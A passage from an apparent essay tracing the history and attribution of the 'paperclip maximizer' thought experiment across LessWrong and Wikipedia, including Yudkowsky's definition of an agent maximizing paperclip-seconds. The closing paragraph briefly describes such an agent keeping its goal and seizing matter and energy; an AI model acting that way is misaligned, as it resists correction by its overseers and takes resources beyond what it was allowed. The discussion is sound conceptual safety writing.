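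These objections are convincing about the term's meaning. Most people who say "paperclip maximizer" mean the literal version, whatever Yudkowsky first intended, and his priority would not make their usage a mistake. The new name has not settled the matter outside the wiki entry either. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, calls Yudkowsky the "original creator" and says he regrets his formulation, but keeps the old name.

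Wikipedia's article changed less. In February 2022 it credited Bostrom alone. By late 2026 it said that the example "was mentioned" in both Yudkowsky's post and Bostrom's paper, which is accurate and leaves open who thought of it. Its editors still describe an AI told to make paperclips, so they have added Yudkowsky's name without adopting his interpretation.

A second LessWrong page, *Paperclip maximizer*, keeps the literal idea but does not attribute it to anyone. Yudkowsky wrote the page, other users have edited it, and it last changed in October 2025. Yudkowsky defines an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Each paperclip is weighted by how many seconds it lasts, so ten that last a minute count as much as one that lasts ten minutes. He uses the agent to illustrate why such a machine would keep its goal and seek matter and energy. The definition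 covers both an AI ordered to make paperclips and one that arrived at the goal by accident.
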